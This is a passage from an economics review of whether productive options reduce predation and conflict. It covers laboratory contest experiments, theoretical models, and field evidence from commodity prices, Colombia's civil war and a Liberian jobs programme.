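Without the option, attackers spent 3 units more than in equilibrium and finished with 15.8 units on average, when they could have kept 20 by never attacking. With the option, they overspent by only about 1 unit. On the recalculated figures, then, the incentives account for 1.5 units of the fall in spending, and the other 2 come from attackers overspending by less. On the printed figures, the incentives account for almost none of the fall.

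The option to produce may have reduced overspending because every attack above 3 units now meant giving up some production. Another possibility is that people who come to a laboratory to play a game don't like to leave their money unused, and production gave them another use for it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters outside the laboratory, because attackers who already attack no more than is profitable would have no overspending to reduce.

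Reddmann and colleagues conclude that the option to produce made conflict less intense but no less frequent. Their claim about frequency is too strong, because it rests only on the drops in attacks and in attackers' victories not being statistically significant. They estimate that the share of rounds with an attack fell by 8 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 2. For victories, the range runs from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 2. In the recalculated equilibrium, attacks fall by 5 points and victories by 8, so the data are compatible with both the equilibrium and no change.

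Attackers met the cost of production in 68% of rounds and defenders in 59%. The difference in their earnings grew from 8.4 units a round to 15.4, and Reddmann and colleagues warn that such gaps could set the stage for future conflicts. But attackers earned a little more than twice as much as defenders with or without the option to produce, and defenders' earnings almost doubled with it. Whether the option increased inequality depends on whether one counts units or shares, but a defender choosing between the two games would pick the one with production.

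### Defenders follow attackers

Because the same two people met 60 times, Reddmann and colleagues could see how each reacted to the other's last move. If an attacker spent 10 units more in one round, the defender spent about 3 units more on defence in the next, whether or not production was available. When it was, the defender also put 2.7 units less into production, so almost all the extra defence came from there.

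Where both sides could produce, neither the attackers' attacks nor their production depended on what the defender had just done. A shared trend, such as both players calming down over the hour, cannot explain the defenders' reaction, because it would have shown up in the attackers' figures too.

Having to guess when an attack will come helps to explain why defenders produced less often. An attacker can decide in advance to produce this round and attack the next, while a defender has to guess, and people guess from the last round. In theory they shouldn't, because a defender who relaxes after a quiet round is easy to surprise. In *Give peace a chance*, a news article from Leiden University, Reddmann compares the two roles to Russia, which can keep its economy running while it attacks, and Ukraine, which has to put everything into its defence. He adds that the war is many times more complex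 than the game.

Another experiment in Reddmann's thesis suggests that production also has to be dependable. Groups of three could contribute to a shared project that paid all their members, or join in a conflict with another group. When the project's returns became unpredictable, attackers contributed less to it and attacked more. The extra attacks were unprofitable, and both attackers and defenders earned less. The random cost in the production experiment may therefore have weakened the option's effect, but nobody has run the same game with a fixed cost to check.

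### The experiment that would test the rest

Everyone in the Leiden experiment either had no option to produce or had the same costly option as their opponent. The experiment therefore left out the two cases that Méder and colleagues single out as the most extreme, a cheap option for the defender alone and a costly one for the attacker alone. The predictions for these two cases have not been tested.

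Four groups would be enough: one in which nobody can produce, one in which only the attacker can, one in which only the defender can, and one in which both can. The cost should be fixed and known to everyone. If each player has 20 units, an option that costs 3 and pays 25 separates the groups well. When players can spend any fraction of a unit, the average attack in equilibrium is 5.3 if nobody can produce, 4.0 if both can, and 16.3 if only the defender can. (The table above gives 5.0 instead of 5.3 because it assumes whole units.) Running the same four groups with a cost of 13 and a reward of 30 would test the prediction for costly options, that giving the option to the attacker alone should lower the average attack to 1.4.

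The most informative group is the one in which only the attacker has the cheap option. Theory predicts no change in attacks there, because the attacker can produce and still afford its strongest attack. If attacks fell anyway, from the 7.9 units that people actually spend towards the equilibrium figure, something other than the production they give up would have to be the cause.

A fifth group could check this directly. Its players would have an option that costs 3 and pays back 3, which would give them something to do without changing anyone's incentives.

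The test statistics that Reddmann and colleagues report imply that average attack spending varied between pairs with a standard deviation of about 5.4 units without the option and 2.7 with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 units, each group would need between 70 and 115 pairs, depending on which standard deviation applies to the new groups. Far fewer pairs would be enough to detect the jump to 16.3. The Leiden groups, at about 60 pairs each, were large enough to detect the fall observed there, but a true effect half that size could easily have gone undetected.

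Varying whether winners can take the output would also be worthwhile, since in theory this should matter as much as who can produce. But it would double the number of groups with a productive defender, so it is probably better left for a second experiment.

### When every unit is either arms or output

Older experiments mostly use the guns-and-butter model, in which people must divide one budget between production and attack. Production is always available, so these experiments cannot compare behavior with and without a productive option. They show how people use that option when other conditions change.

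Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, ran 24 experiments with 279 people. In each pair, players divided their endowments between production and fighting, then split their joint output in proportion to what each had spent on fighting. When the experimenters increased the advantage of outspending the other player on fighting, people produced less, as the model predicts.

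They also found the paradox of power, in which poorer players fought harder relative to their means and narrowed the gap. *The Paradox of Power* (2008), by the same economists, reports that the richer side widens its lead only when conflict is decisive enough. The extra wealth from a productive option may therefore not make the richer of two parties safer.

Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2013), in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, changed the game in ways that make peace easier to recognise. If neither player spends anything on fighting, both keep their output. Otherwise a lottery picks the winner, who decides how much of the loser's output to take. Each player's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending on fighting. Each of the 76 participants played ten rounds against changing strangers and ten with a fixed partner.

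In equilibrium, both players spend half their endowment on fighting. People playing against strangers started at 52% but were spending 71.5% by the tenth round. By then, four in five were spending more than half, though a player who only wants to earn money has no reason to, whatever they expect from the other player. Players who had been the weaker side in one round spent more in the next, while those who had been the stronger side did not cut back, so spending kept rising. Winners took 98% of what the losers had made.

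Fixed partners spent much less, 38% on average, but few pairs spent close to that. Of the 38 pairs, 25 never had a peaceful round, and they spent 54.5%. The other 13 spent 6.5% and did not fight from the fourth round until the last. Five of these pairs were peaceful from the first round. In the others, one player had to stop fighting while the other was still armed, and whether peace followed depended on how much the winner then took. Peace followed in the next round 44% of the time when the winner took little from the player who had disarmed, and 6% of the time when the winner took a lot.

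Strangers and partners had the same budget and the same return from production, so the fall from 63% to 38% came entirely from people meeting again. This makes the Leiden figures harder to apply to raids between strangers, because every Leiden pair stayed together. Even so, only seven of the 121 Leiden pairs spent nothing on conflict in all 60 rounds.

In further versions of the game, Lacomba and colleagues let losers destroy their own output before the winner could take it. Among strangers, this sometimes led to less fighting and higher total earnings, although the return on work was unchanged. The threat of destroying output can partly protect it from attack.

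### When the attacker can see the defence

Anderton and Carter (1997), in *An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict*, tested Grossman and Kim's model, in which the defender moves first, dividing an endowment between production and defence. The attacker sees the result, then divides its own endowment between production and predation. Players alternated between the two roles over eight decision periods and faced a new opponent each time.

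The experimenters varied how effective attack was relative to defence. The model predicts no predation when attack is weak, full predation when it is stronger and partial predation when it is very strong, presumably because a small attack is then enough. Play clearly converged on these predictions, mostly within the first several periods.

This result fits the theory much better than the overspending in simultaneous contests does. The likely reason is that an attacker who can see the defence can calculate the best response without having to guess or be unpredictable. This suggests that the conclusions in the last column of the previous section's table, where the defender moves first, may be more reliable guides to behaviour than those that rest on mixed strategies. But Anderton and Carter varied how effective attack was, not the return from production, so the table's prediction that helping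 only the defender breaks the peace is still untested.

### When a person must choose between the two

Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, built Becker's assumption into the rules of their experiment. In each of 30 rounds, every player in a group of ten chose to be either a producer or a predator. Predators spent all their time taking. Producers divided their time between work and defence, and the producers' average defence determined how much of the output they kept.

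In this game, predators earn more than producers unless producers spend at least 3.4 times as much time on defence as on work. In equilibrium, seven of the ten players are predators, and the other three are producers who spend 70% of their time on defence. Predators earn 60 cents a round and producers earn 41 cents.

Three groups played this version. On average over the last ten rounds, producers spent 56% of their time on defence, which was too little, and slightly more than seven of the ten players chose predation. One group did far worse. Its defence fell to 29%, and in two rounds all ten players became predators, so nobody produced anything to take.

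Three other groups had an eleventh player, whom Duffy and Kim call the government, who set the share of time that every producer had to spend on defence and earned the same as a producer. The best choice is 80%, because producers then spend four times as long on defence as on work, so predation never pays and everyone earns $1.20 a round. The governments found this level by about the tenth round. In the last ten rounds, defence averaged 79% and there was about one predator every two rounds. Each government also tried 70% at some point, hoping that the others would go on producing anyway, but this failed.

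The two versions offered the same work at the same return. Raising the return would not have reduced predation, because predators take a share of output and their income would have risen in the same proportion as the producers'. Predation stopped because someone enforced enough defence to make it less profitable than producing. Substitution is most likely when a person cannot work and rob on the same day, but even then a better-paid job need not reduce robbery if robbers take a share of what the job produces.

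### Arming without attacking

In most of these games, buying arms means fighting. Baier, Seelos and Rittmannsberger (2024), in *Peace in an unequal world*, followed Garfinkel and Syropoulos in separating the decision to arm from the decision to fight. In a design in the AEA RCT Registry that matches their study, players divide an endowment between production and arms and say whether they want to start a conflict. Both keep what they have produced unless at least one chooses conflict, in which case fighting destroys 55% of the output and the winner takes the rest.

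Fighting destroyed more than half of the output, so two equally rich players could live in peace without arms, but unarmed peace was rare. One of the most common choices was armed peace, buying weapons without using them, although it was not the best strategy in either group. Inequality led to more conflicts and more arms.

Inequality has this effect in theory as well. If one player has 80 tokens and the other 120, the poorer player can secretly buy a single weapon, attack, and win 45% of about 200 tokens, or 90, which is more than the 80 it gets from peace. A gift of slightly more than 10 tokens from the richer player would remove the temptation. Baier and Rittmannsberger (2025) registered an experiment with these endowments, in which some of the richer players can make such gifts, and planned for 112 to 140 participants. They have not posted results in the registry. It would be the most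 direct test so far of whether a transfer can prevent an attack when players fund arms and production from the same budget. The earlier finding that attackers spent gifts on further aggression gives some reason to doubt that it can.

### When peace pays more but costs no arms

Some experiments change how much peace is worth without making players choose between production and arms. *War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025) reports a game in which players decide whether to keep the status quo or challenge a rival while their economic prospects decline, stay constant or improve. Challenges were most common when prospects declined and least common when they improved. This fits the idea that people with more to lose fight less. Jiang and colleagues explain the pattern with psychological costs and reciprocity. The result does not show that production displaces attack, because a challenge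 in this game is a yes-or-no decision and does not use money that could have gone into production.

*Can Violence Harm Cooperation* (De Luca, Sekeris and Spengler, 2018) examines the opposite effect, of predation on production. Pairs of students at the University of York drew points from a common pool that partly regrew, like a fishery. Each round they could take a little, take a lot, or force a costly division of whatever was left. Forcing a division did not use up money that could have gone into harvesting. For half of the 116 students, forcing a division destroyed 60% of the pool, so it was never worthwhile.

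Students who could profitably force a division of the pool took more from it in the early rounds, before anyone was likely to force one. They seem to have expected a forced division eventually, and so saw less point in preserving the pool. An option to extract a shared resource may therefore fail as a peaceful alternative well before any violence starts, and a count of attacks would miss this failure.

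The closest laboratory parallel to Friedman's argument about supply chains is an arms race game by Abbink and colleagues (2019). Both players can buy weapons, and the one with more can pay to strike, which almost wipes out the other's ability to earn. A strike destroys wealth without capturing it, so the chance to trade makes peace more valuable without giving an attacker more to gain. When the players could trade to their mutual benefit, the risk of a strike fell. Even under these favourable conditions, costly arms races did not necessarily become less likely, and players kept buying weapons that they mostly did not use.

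## Working out what higher incomes do to wages and to the prize

The conflicts so far have involved two sides, or a few players in a laboratory, and the pay for work was set from outside. In a region or a country, thousands of people choose between working and taking, and their choices help to set both the wage and the prize. A good harvest raises a farmhand's wage, but it also fills the barns he might rob. Esteban and Ray (2016), in *Conflict and Development*, list the belief that conflict declines with economic growth among common perceptions that need a critical look. Whether growth reduces conflict depends on whether the wage or the prize rises faster.

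### When anyone can become a predator

In Usher's model of a society of farmers, rulers and bandits, people can leave farming for banditry if it pays better. Each new bandit leaves fewer farmers to rob and more rivals for the loot, which brings the two incomes closer together. Grossman and Kim (2002), in *Predation, Efficiency, and Inequality*, credit Usher's 1987 work with starting this family of models and use a version that Grossman (1998) had already solved in *Producers and Predators*.

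In that version, a producer divides his resources between work and guarding. Suppose there are R predators for every producer, and he spends G units on guarding for each unit he spends on work. He then keeps the share 1/(1 + θR/G) of his output, where θ measures how effective predators are. His best choice of G is √(θR). If everyone is equally productive, producers and predators earn the same when R equals θ.

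If θ = ¼ and each person could produce 100 units by doing nothing else, one person in five becomes a predator. Each producer spends a fifth of his resources on guarding, produces 80 units, loses 16 to predators and keeps 64. Each predator takes 16 units from each of four producers, so he also ends up with 64.

If everyone's productivity doubles, producers keep 128, predators collect 128, and one person in five is still a predator. Gonzalez found the same result for people who divide their time between working and stealing, and the guns-and-butter model gives the same result for two armed rivals.

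Uneven gains are another matter. Suppose half the people are more productive than the rest by a factor of g, and nobody's productivity helps him to rob. Setting the income of a predator equal to that of a less productive producer gives

√(R/θ) = 1 + (1 + R)(g − 1)/2.

With θ = ¼ again, the share of people who become predators is as follows.

| Productivity of the better-off half, relative to the rest (g) | Share of people who are predators |
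|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 1.25 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 32% |
| 2 | 50% |

In the last row, everyone in the less productive half has given up work. Doubling what they can produce would bring the share back down to 20%. A new technology that only the better-off half can use raises the share, although it makes nobody less productive. So the first question, who gets the productive option, matters as much here as it did with two sides.

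Grossman and Kim draw the odd conclusion that unequal productive ability can leave everyone better off. Some people will become predators however equal the society is, and their productive ability then goes to waste. If one person in five had no productive ability and the other four had 125 units each, the average would still be 100, but everyone, including the predators, would end up with 80 units instead of 64. This is a thought experiment about a model in which nobody can organise a police force, and few people would want to act on it. It does show how much people can lose to predation even when it looks stable.

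### A lasting rise in income and a single bad year

In their survey *Civil War*, Blattman and Miguel (2010) call the link between low income per person and civil war one of the most robust in the field. The world's poorest countries have several times as many civil wars as those in the richest quarter. The usual explanation is that poor people have little to lose by fighting.

The political scientist James Fearon objected that although poor people have little to lose by fighting, a poor country also offers little to win. As Blattman and Miguel summarise his point, if the state's revenue comes entirely from taxes on its citizens' incomes, higher incomes raise both what people give up by fighting and the value of capturing the state, so income may have no effect on conflict.

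In *Economic shocks and civil war*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009) separate two patterns that are often confused. Poor countries have more civil wars, and civil wars also tend to break out after income falls. They find that the little that fighters give up by fighting explains the second pattern but not the first, because a temporary fall in income reduces what a fighter gives up today without reducing the value of victory in later years.

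In a simple example, two groups each farm half a valley. This year's harvest is worth 100 to each group, and all later harvests from its land are worth another 400. A group that attacks by surprise wins 55% of the time. The fighting destroys half of this year's harvest on both sides, and the winner takes both groups' remaining harvest and land. A group has 500 if it keeps the peace and can expect 0.55 × (100 + 800) = 495 if it attacks, so it does not attack.

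| | This year's harvest, each | Later harvests, each | Keep the peace | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 100 | 400 | 500 | 495 |
| Income doubles for good | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 990 |
| Income halves for good | 50 | 200 | 250 | 247.5 |
| One bad year | 60 | 400 | 460 | 473 |
| One good year | 140 | 400 | 540 | 517 |

A permanent change scales every number in the row, so the better choice stays the same. But with these figures, a single year's harvest below 89 makes war the better choice.

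Fear of attack can lead a group to strike first even though it would prefer peace. Suppose that a group caught by surprise wins 45% of the time, and that if both attack at once, each wins half the time. In a normal year, a group does better to strike first if it puts the chance of being attacked above 10%. After one good year, that threshold rises to 33%. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Mutual fear and civil war*, build their theory on this balance between what fighters give up by mobilising and their fear of attack.

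The effect of expected growth is harder to judge. Blattman and Miguel report that in this line of research, expected growth reduces the risk of war today. In the valley it raises the risk, because the winner gets the growth too. If everyone learns that later harvests will be worth 500 to each group instead of 400, keeping the peace is worth 600 and attacking is worth 605. The prediction holds only if conquest would destroy the growth. If the extra 100 came from selling to a town that would stop buying after a conquest, peace would be worth 600 and an attack only 495.

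Poor countries may have more civil wars for reasons other than low opportunity cost. Part of the correlation exists because wars make countries poor. Fearon and David Laitin argue that poor states have weak armies and few roads, which makes rebels hard to find. In *The Logic of Political Violence*, Besley and Persson find that violence follows shocks that can affect wages and aid, but only in countries without cohesive political institutions.

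*Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Satyanath, Miguel and Sergenti, 2004) provides the best-known evidence on bad years. It uses changes in rainfall to estimate how economic growth affected conflict in 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999. Conflict does not affect rainfall, so this method isolates changes in growth that conflict did not cause. A fall in growth of five percentage points raised the likelihood of conflict in the following year by half.

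Later work has cast doubt on this result. In a comment on it, Antonio Ciccone pointed out that rainfall can drop from one year to the next either because this year is dry or because last year was unusually wet. He traced the correlation to wet years well before the conflict, which is hard to reconcile with drought driving farmers to fight. Rain also affects roads, and therefore how easily an army can move. World market prices are a better test, partly because the prices of different goods can have opposite effects on conflict.

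### Which industry booms

*Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó 2008, published 2011) adds predation to a standard model of a small country that trades at world prices. The country has one industry that uses a lot of capital per worker, like oil, and another that uses a lot of labour, like coffee. Workers can also join a third sector that produces nothing and takes a share of what the others make. They move into it until robbing and working pay the same. Because this sector uses only labour, its size depends on the wage relative to everything there is to take, including the income of capital.

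The main result is that a boom in the labour-intensive industry lowers predation and a boom in the capital-intensive industry raises it. When the price of oil rises, for example, the oil industry expands and draws capital and workers out of coffee. Coffee releases more workers per unit of capital than oil can absorb at the old wage, so the wage falls, the return to capital rises, and some workers turn to robbery.

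Dal Bó and Dal Bó give an example that is easy to solve. The country has 100 workers and 100 units of capital. Capital receives two-thirds of the revenue in one industry, and labour receives two-thirds in the other. If N workers become predators, they take the share N/(150 + N) of all output. The condition for equal pay then reduces to

N = 100 × (return to capital ÷ wage) − 50.

When the price of the capital-intensive good rises from 0.90 to 0.95 times the price of the labour-intensive good, the number of workers who are predators rises from 23 to 36. The wage firms pay falls by 5% and the return to capital rises by 11%. The total value of the country's output falls by 5%, even though one of its goods sells at a better price, because 13 more people have stopped producing. A boom in the labour-intensive good that moved the relative price back from 0.95 to 0.90 would take 13 people out of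 predation.

An oil boom may not lower wages at first, when nobody can turn a coffee farm into an oil well. Dal Bó and Dal Bó therefore also solve a version in which capital cannot move between industries. With 50 units of fixed capital in each industry, a 50% rise in the price of the capital-intensive good raises wages by 14%. The number of predators still grows from 20 workers to 29, because the income of capital rises even more, by 30%.

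A rise in wages is not a reliable sign that predation will fall. Becker's offender compares his wage with a fixed haul, but here the haul rises too, and it can rise more than the wage.

In the model's example with a price of 0.90, the number of predators falls from 23 to 8 if the government adds 10% to the pay of everyone who works and taxes capital to cover the cost. The owners of capital lose a little at that price, but at 0.98 or above they come out ahead because they gain more from the fall in theft than they pay in tax. Distributing the same money as a grant to everyone would not reduce predation, since predators would receive it too.

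Dal Bó and Dal Bó apply their result to "conflict diamonds", the rough stones that rebels sell to pay for their wars. Governments and the diamond trade set up a certification scheme, the Kimberley Process, to keep these stones off the market. But if diamond mining uses little labour, a legal diamond industry can also increase predation, by raising the prize more than the wage.

The result depends on predation being more labour-intensive than the economy as a whole, which fits burglars and most guerrillas. If predation used more capital per worker than the rest of the economy, the predictions would reverse, so a militia that depends on expensive weapons might respond differently.

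In the model, predation pulls workers out of the labour-intensive industry and so leaves the country more dependent on the capital-intensive one. War can therefore cause dependence on oil as well as result from it. Comparing countries cannot separate the two effects, so the better studies of the "resource curse" follow what happens when world prices change.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, tested this theory on the Colombian civil war, in which left-wing guerrillas fought the government and right-wing paramilitaries. Their data cover guerrilla attacks, paramilitary attacks, clashes and deaths in more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. The records come from newspapers and Catholic priests in remote areas.

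For each good, Dube and Vargas multiplied the world price by the amount each municipality produced. They tested whether, when the price moved, violence changed more in municipalities that produced a lot of the good. This comparison removes the effect of anything permanent about a place, such as mountains that suit both coffee and guerrillas. Because farmers may choose what to grow with the violence in mind, Dube and Vargas used rainfall and temperature to predict how much coffee each municipality grew.

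Between 1997 and 2003, the price of coffee fell by 68%. Relative to places without coffee, the average coffee municipality had 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks, 22% more clashes and 14% more deaths. Wages and hours of work also fell further where people grew more coffee.

Oil showed the opposite pattern. Its price rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks rose by an additional 14% in the average oil municipality. Local governments there collected more in royalties, and kidnappings of politicians and other leaders increased. Dube and Vargas call the mechanism behind the coffee result the opportunity cost effect and the one behind the oil result the rapacity effect. They found the coffee pattern again for sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco, and the oil pattern for coal and gold.

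The coffee result is strong evidence that work can draw people away from fighting. Cheaper coffee is also less worth stealing, which by itself should have reduced violence. Violence rose anyway, so the effect of lower wages must have outweighed the effect of the smaller prize. The estimate combines these two opposing effects, so the effect of wages alone was probably larger.

The 2009 draft by Dube and Vargas describes how each mechanism worked. Guerrillas and paramilitaries both recruited rural labourers. The paramilitaries reportedly paid regular wages above the legal minimum, and former members of the ELN, the smaller guerrilla army, said they had received salaries too. Some former fighters of the FARC, the larger guerrilla army, had received only occasional payments, but the FARC gave all its members food and clothing, which could draw people in when times were bad. In oil areas, armed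 groups drilled into pipelines, sold the stolen oil and took a share of town budgets. One group controlled more than half of the budgets of six oil municipalities.

The evidence counts against two other explanations for the violence. Satellite images show no extra coca in coffee municipalities, as there should have been if farmers had replaced coffee with coca and the drug trade had brought the violence. Violence also did not rise most where the paramilitaries' allies ran the council, as it should have if local politicians had invited the paramilitaries in to guard the oil.

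These estimates all compare places with one another, a limit that better data would not remove. If fighters leave a cattle town for a coffee town because recruits are cheaper there, violence falls in one and rises in the other, and the estimate measures the difference. The figures show that the price of coffee affected which places had the worst of the war, but they are weaker evidence about how much war there was in total.

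### Farm prices and the outbreak of civil war

In 2021 Graeme Blair, Darin Christensen and Aaron Rudkin pooled 46 natural experiments on commodity prices and conflict. Across all commodities, price changes had no average effect on conflict. But higher prices for farm goods reduced conflict where farmers grew them, and higher prices for oil and gas increased it.

The evidence that higher farm prices reduce violence came mostly from smaller conflicts. Bazzi and Blattman's *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (2014), the one study in the pool that examined the start of full civil wars, found little sign of this effect. It found that even large price shocks in high-risk countries did not start new conflicts, although rising prices seemed to make existing wars somewhat shorter and less deadly. If that is right, a better income might persuade a fighter to go home but would not stop a war from beginning.

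Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, reanalyzed Bazzi and Blattman's data, which cover 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, and reached a different conclusion. The results differ because the two studies use different methods to build a price index for a country that exports several goods.

Bazzi and Blattman weighted each good by its share of the country's exports in recent years, so the weights changed over time. Suppose a tonne of coffee costs $4,000, a tonne of cocoa costs $2,000, and neither price moves. Unrest closes the cocoa region, and coffee goes from half of the country's exports to three-quarters. An index that averages the logarithms of the two prices with these weights rises by 19%, so early trouble at home looks like a rise in world prices. Using older export shares does not fully solve this, because political trouble often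 disrupts an economy well before a war starts.

Ciccone fixed the weights instead. With fixed weights, a one-standard-deviation (typical) rise in farm prices made a civil war about 30% less likely to start. The effect was stronger in Sub-Saharan Africa after 1980. An index that follows only each country's main farm export gave weaker results in the same direction. With changing weights, the estimate was less than half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

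The argument for fixed weights is a good one, and it predates Ciccone's work. The economists Angus Deaton and Ronald Miller made it in 1995, in a study of African growth and politics. Fixed weights go out of date, but the resulting measurement error should hide a real effect more often than create a false one. The results still call for some caution. Civil wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year rarely start, so 30% is a large share of a small number. Several of the African estimates also fall just short of the 5% significance threshold, and the data stop in 2007.

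The economist who challenged the evidence on rainfall also finds that farm prices matter, which is somewhat reassuring. His result mainly concerns what people give up by fighting, since higher prices for a country's crops benefit many workers. But a national index cannot show who received the money or whether any would-be rebel changed his mind.

### Crops, mines and fish

Labour intensity predicts the broad pattern well, but it fails for minerals that people dig by hand. Panning for gold takes a lot of labour, so in Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model a higher gold price should draw men away from fighting. But Blair and his colleagues found that higher prices for these artisanal minerals increased conflict, while higher prices for minerals from commercial mines had no clear effect.

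This is probably because the output is so easy to take. A man with a rifle can stand at the edge of the pit and demand a share of every bag, so when the price rises, he earns more along with the miners. Taking a share from ten thousand coffee growers spread over a mountain range is much harder.

Oil allows a cleaner test of the same idea, because some of it is offshore. In the model, offshore and onshore oil are equally capital-intensive and so should have the same effect. Ciccone cites Andersen and colleagues (2022), who studied 132 countries between 1962 and 2009 and found that higher oil prices escalated conflict in countries with a lot of onshore oil and reduced it in countries whose oil was mostly offshore. A rebel group can drill into a pipeline but can hardly hold a platform 100 kilometres out at sea, while the government receives revenue from both. This is close to the comparison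 between capturable and secure output in the two-sided contest, and the effects go in the same direction.

Commercial mines are more disputed. A 2017 study of Africa by Nicolas Berman, Mathieu Couttenier and colleagues divided the continent into a grid of small squares and compared the locations of mines for 14 minerals with records of violence between 1997 and 2010. Violence rose around a mine when the world price of its mineral rose. They estimate that the long climb in mineral prices might account for up to a quarter of the average level of violence in African countries over those years. They also found that once an armed group took control of a mining area, its fighting spread elsewhere. So besides tempting attackers, the prize paid for later attacks, much as gifts did in Reddmann's laboratory.

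Blair and his colleagues pooled other studies and found no such effect for commercial minerals. Mines differ a lot in how well their owners guard them and how much of the money stays nearby, so each finding could be right for different places.

Food is the hardest case because a higher price raises the incomes of people who sell it and the living costs of people who buy it. Eoin McGuirk and Marshall Burke (2020) divided violence in Africa into fights to control territory and fights to seize produce. In areas that grow food, higher food prices reduced fights over territory and increased fights over produce. In areas without crops, both kinds increased.

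McGuirk and Burke explain this by who gains from higher food prices. Farmers earn more, so fewer of them become soldiers. People who buy their food get poorer, and the grain they might steal becomes more valuable. The difference between the two kinds of attack also fits the earlier analysis of time. Holding territory takes men away from their fields for months, so they give up more income when harvest prices are higher, whereas raiding a store of maize takes only a night. If both kinds of attack had been counted together, the effects would have partly cancelled, and someone might have concluded that food prices do not matter.

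Sometimes an armed group collects most of the gain even from a crop that needs plenty of workers. Benjamin Crost and Joseph Felter (2020) studied banana exports in the Philippines, where insurgents extort money from the exporters. Higher banana prices increased violence in areas where the insurgents were weak. In areas where they were already strong, violence fell but they gained territory.

Philippine bananas also don't fit the Colombian pattern, in which higher banana prices went with less violence. The crop employs many people in both countries, but the Philippine exporters are large companies with a lot to lose, which makes them good targets for extortion. An option's wages matter less if it also creates a single rich target that can't move.

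The cleanest evidence on the effect of work alone comes from piracy. In a 2016 study of Indonesia, Sebastian Axbard used satellite data to estimate how good the fishing was in each stretch of sea in each month. There were fewer pirate attacks when the fishing was better. Pirates mostly target merchant ships that are passing through, and the cargo is worth the same however good the fishing is. Better fishing therefore raises fishermen's income without changing the prize, a condition that Becker's argument requires and almost no other study meets.

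Work and attack also compete directly in this case, because a crew cannot fish and board a freighter with the same boat on the same night. Good fishing might discourage pirates in another way, by putting more witnesses on the water. Axbard tried several approaches to rule out causes other than income. But the finding is about men who already own boats and know the sea, so it does not show that a higher income would have the same effect on an insurgent who is paid by an organisation.

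The studies of coffee, farm exports and fishing mainly concern the time and effort that work takes away from fighting, while those of onshore oil and mines mainly concern the prize. The food and banana studies cover both, and they are probably the better guide to most development projects, which raise both pay and stocks of goods in the same district.

### What states can take from each other

States can also grow rich by seizing land and minerals or by building industries. The argument about wages and prizes applies to them too, except that a state's soldiers come from its own labour force.

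The political scientist Erik Gartzke has developed this argument for two decades, partly with Dominic Rohner. In Gartzke (2023), *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict*, he argues that development makes conquest a bad investment. Workers become more expensive, and occupying a country takes many of them. The things an occupier can extract, such as crops and minerals, have tended to get cheaper relative to what a modern economy produces, so a developed state would usually do better to buy them.

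In the valley example, doubling all incomes changed nothing because the prize doubled too. Here wages rise faster than the prize, because the new wealth comes from skills, organisation and finance, which an invader has trouble carrying off. An economy that grew rich by pumping more oil would not have this protection, because the prize within its borders would grow too.

Gartzke tested the idea on battle deaths, using three datasets of wars and lesser disputes. Territorial wars tend to be the bloodiest, so if rich states avoid them, fewer people should die in the conflicts they do fight. He found fewer deaths among both the rich states and their opponents. Better medicine and armour would explain why a rich state loses fewer of its own soldiers, but not why its enemies lose fewer too.

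His earlier work found that development makes states less willing to fight over territory but more inclined to fight far from home over other countries' policies or governments, and he does not claim that rich states are peaceful. Predation, in the sense used here, therefore falls, but war may not. A quarrel over an oil field may fade as prosperity makes the oil matter less, but a quarrel over who governs the neighbouring country may not.

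The evidence on extraction is more direct. Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Rohner (2015) measured how far oil fields lie from the borders between countries. War was more likely when one country had oil near the border. When both had oil, war was more likely if one country's fields were much closer to the border than the other's. Oil deep inside a country is as valuable as oil near its border but harder to take, so this comparison, like that of onshore and offshore fields, separates the size of a prize from how easily an attacker can reach it.

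The claim about innovation is harder to test because rich states also tend to be democracies, to trade with each other and to belong to alliances, and some have nuclear weapons. Any of these could keep them from invading their neighbours. Scholars also disagree about whether a conqueror can seize modern wealth. The political scientist Peter Liberman argued in 1996 that a ruthless occupier can profit from occupying an industrial society, as Germany did in western Europe during the Second World War.

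Gartzke opens his paper with Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which he treats as a throwback rather than a refutation. Russia was then a middle-income country that earned much of its money from oil and gas, so the invasion is not strong evidence against a theory about states whose income comes from innovation. But it shows that leaders can want land for reasons that have little to do with the income it would bring.

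## Judging programmes that give would-be attackers work

Researchers can test a jobs programme by drawing lots for its places and comparing people who got an offer with people who did not. They can't do this with a fall in the price of coffee, which lowers the earnings of everyone who picks it. The earlier questions still apply: whether the offer reached would-be attackers, whether it took up time they would have needed for fighting, and whether an armed group could take the proceeds. Most evaluations measure income and opinions more carefully than any of these.

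### Farm work for former fighters

After Liberia's civil wars, some former fighters lived by mining illegally or by occupying rubber plantations. In a field experiment, Blattman and Annan (2016, *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?*) tested a programme that offered such men counselling, training in farming and capital to start a farm. Fourteen months after the programme ended, men who had accepted the offer did more farm work, made more profit from it and spent fewer hours on illicit work.

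Men who accept an offer of farm training probably differ from men who refuse it, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. Researchers usually estimate the effect on "men who had accepted" by comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not, then dividing the difference by the share who accepted. If illicit work falls by an average of 3 hours a week across all the men offered training, and three-quarters of them accepted, the fall among those who accepted is 4 hours. This assumes that the offer did not affect the men who refused it.

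The men moved some of their hours to farming but kept some of their illicit work, as the theory leads one to expect when a farm leaves days free. Illicit work is also not the same as violence. Tapping an occupied plantation takes someone else's wealth, but digging for gold without a licence is closer to production. A programme could therefore end illegal mining without preventing any attacks.

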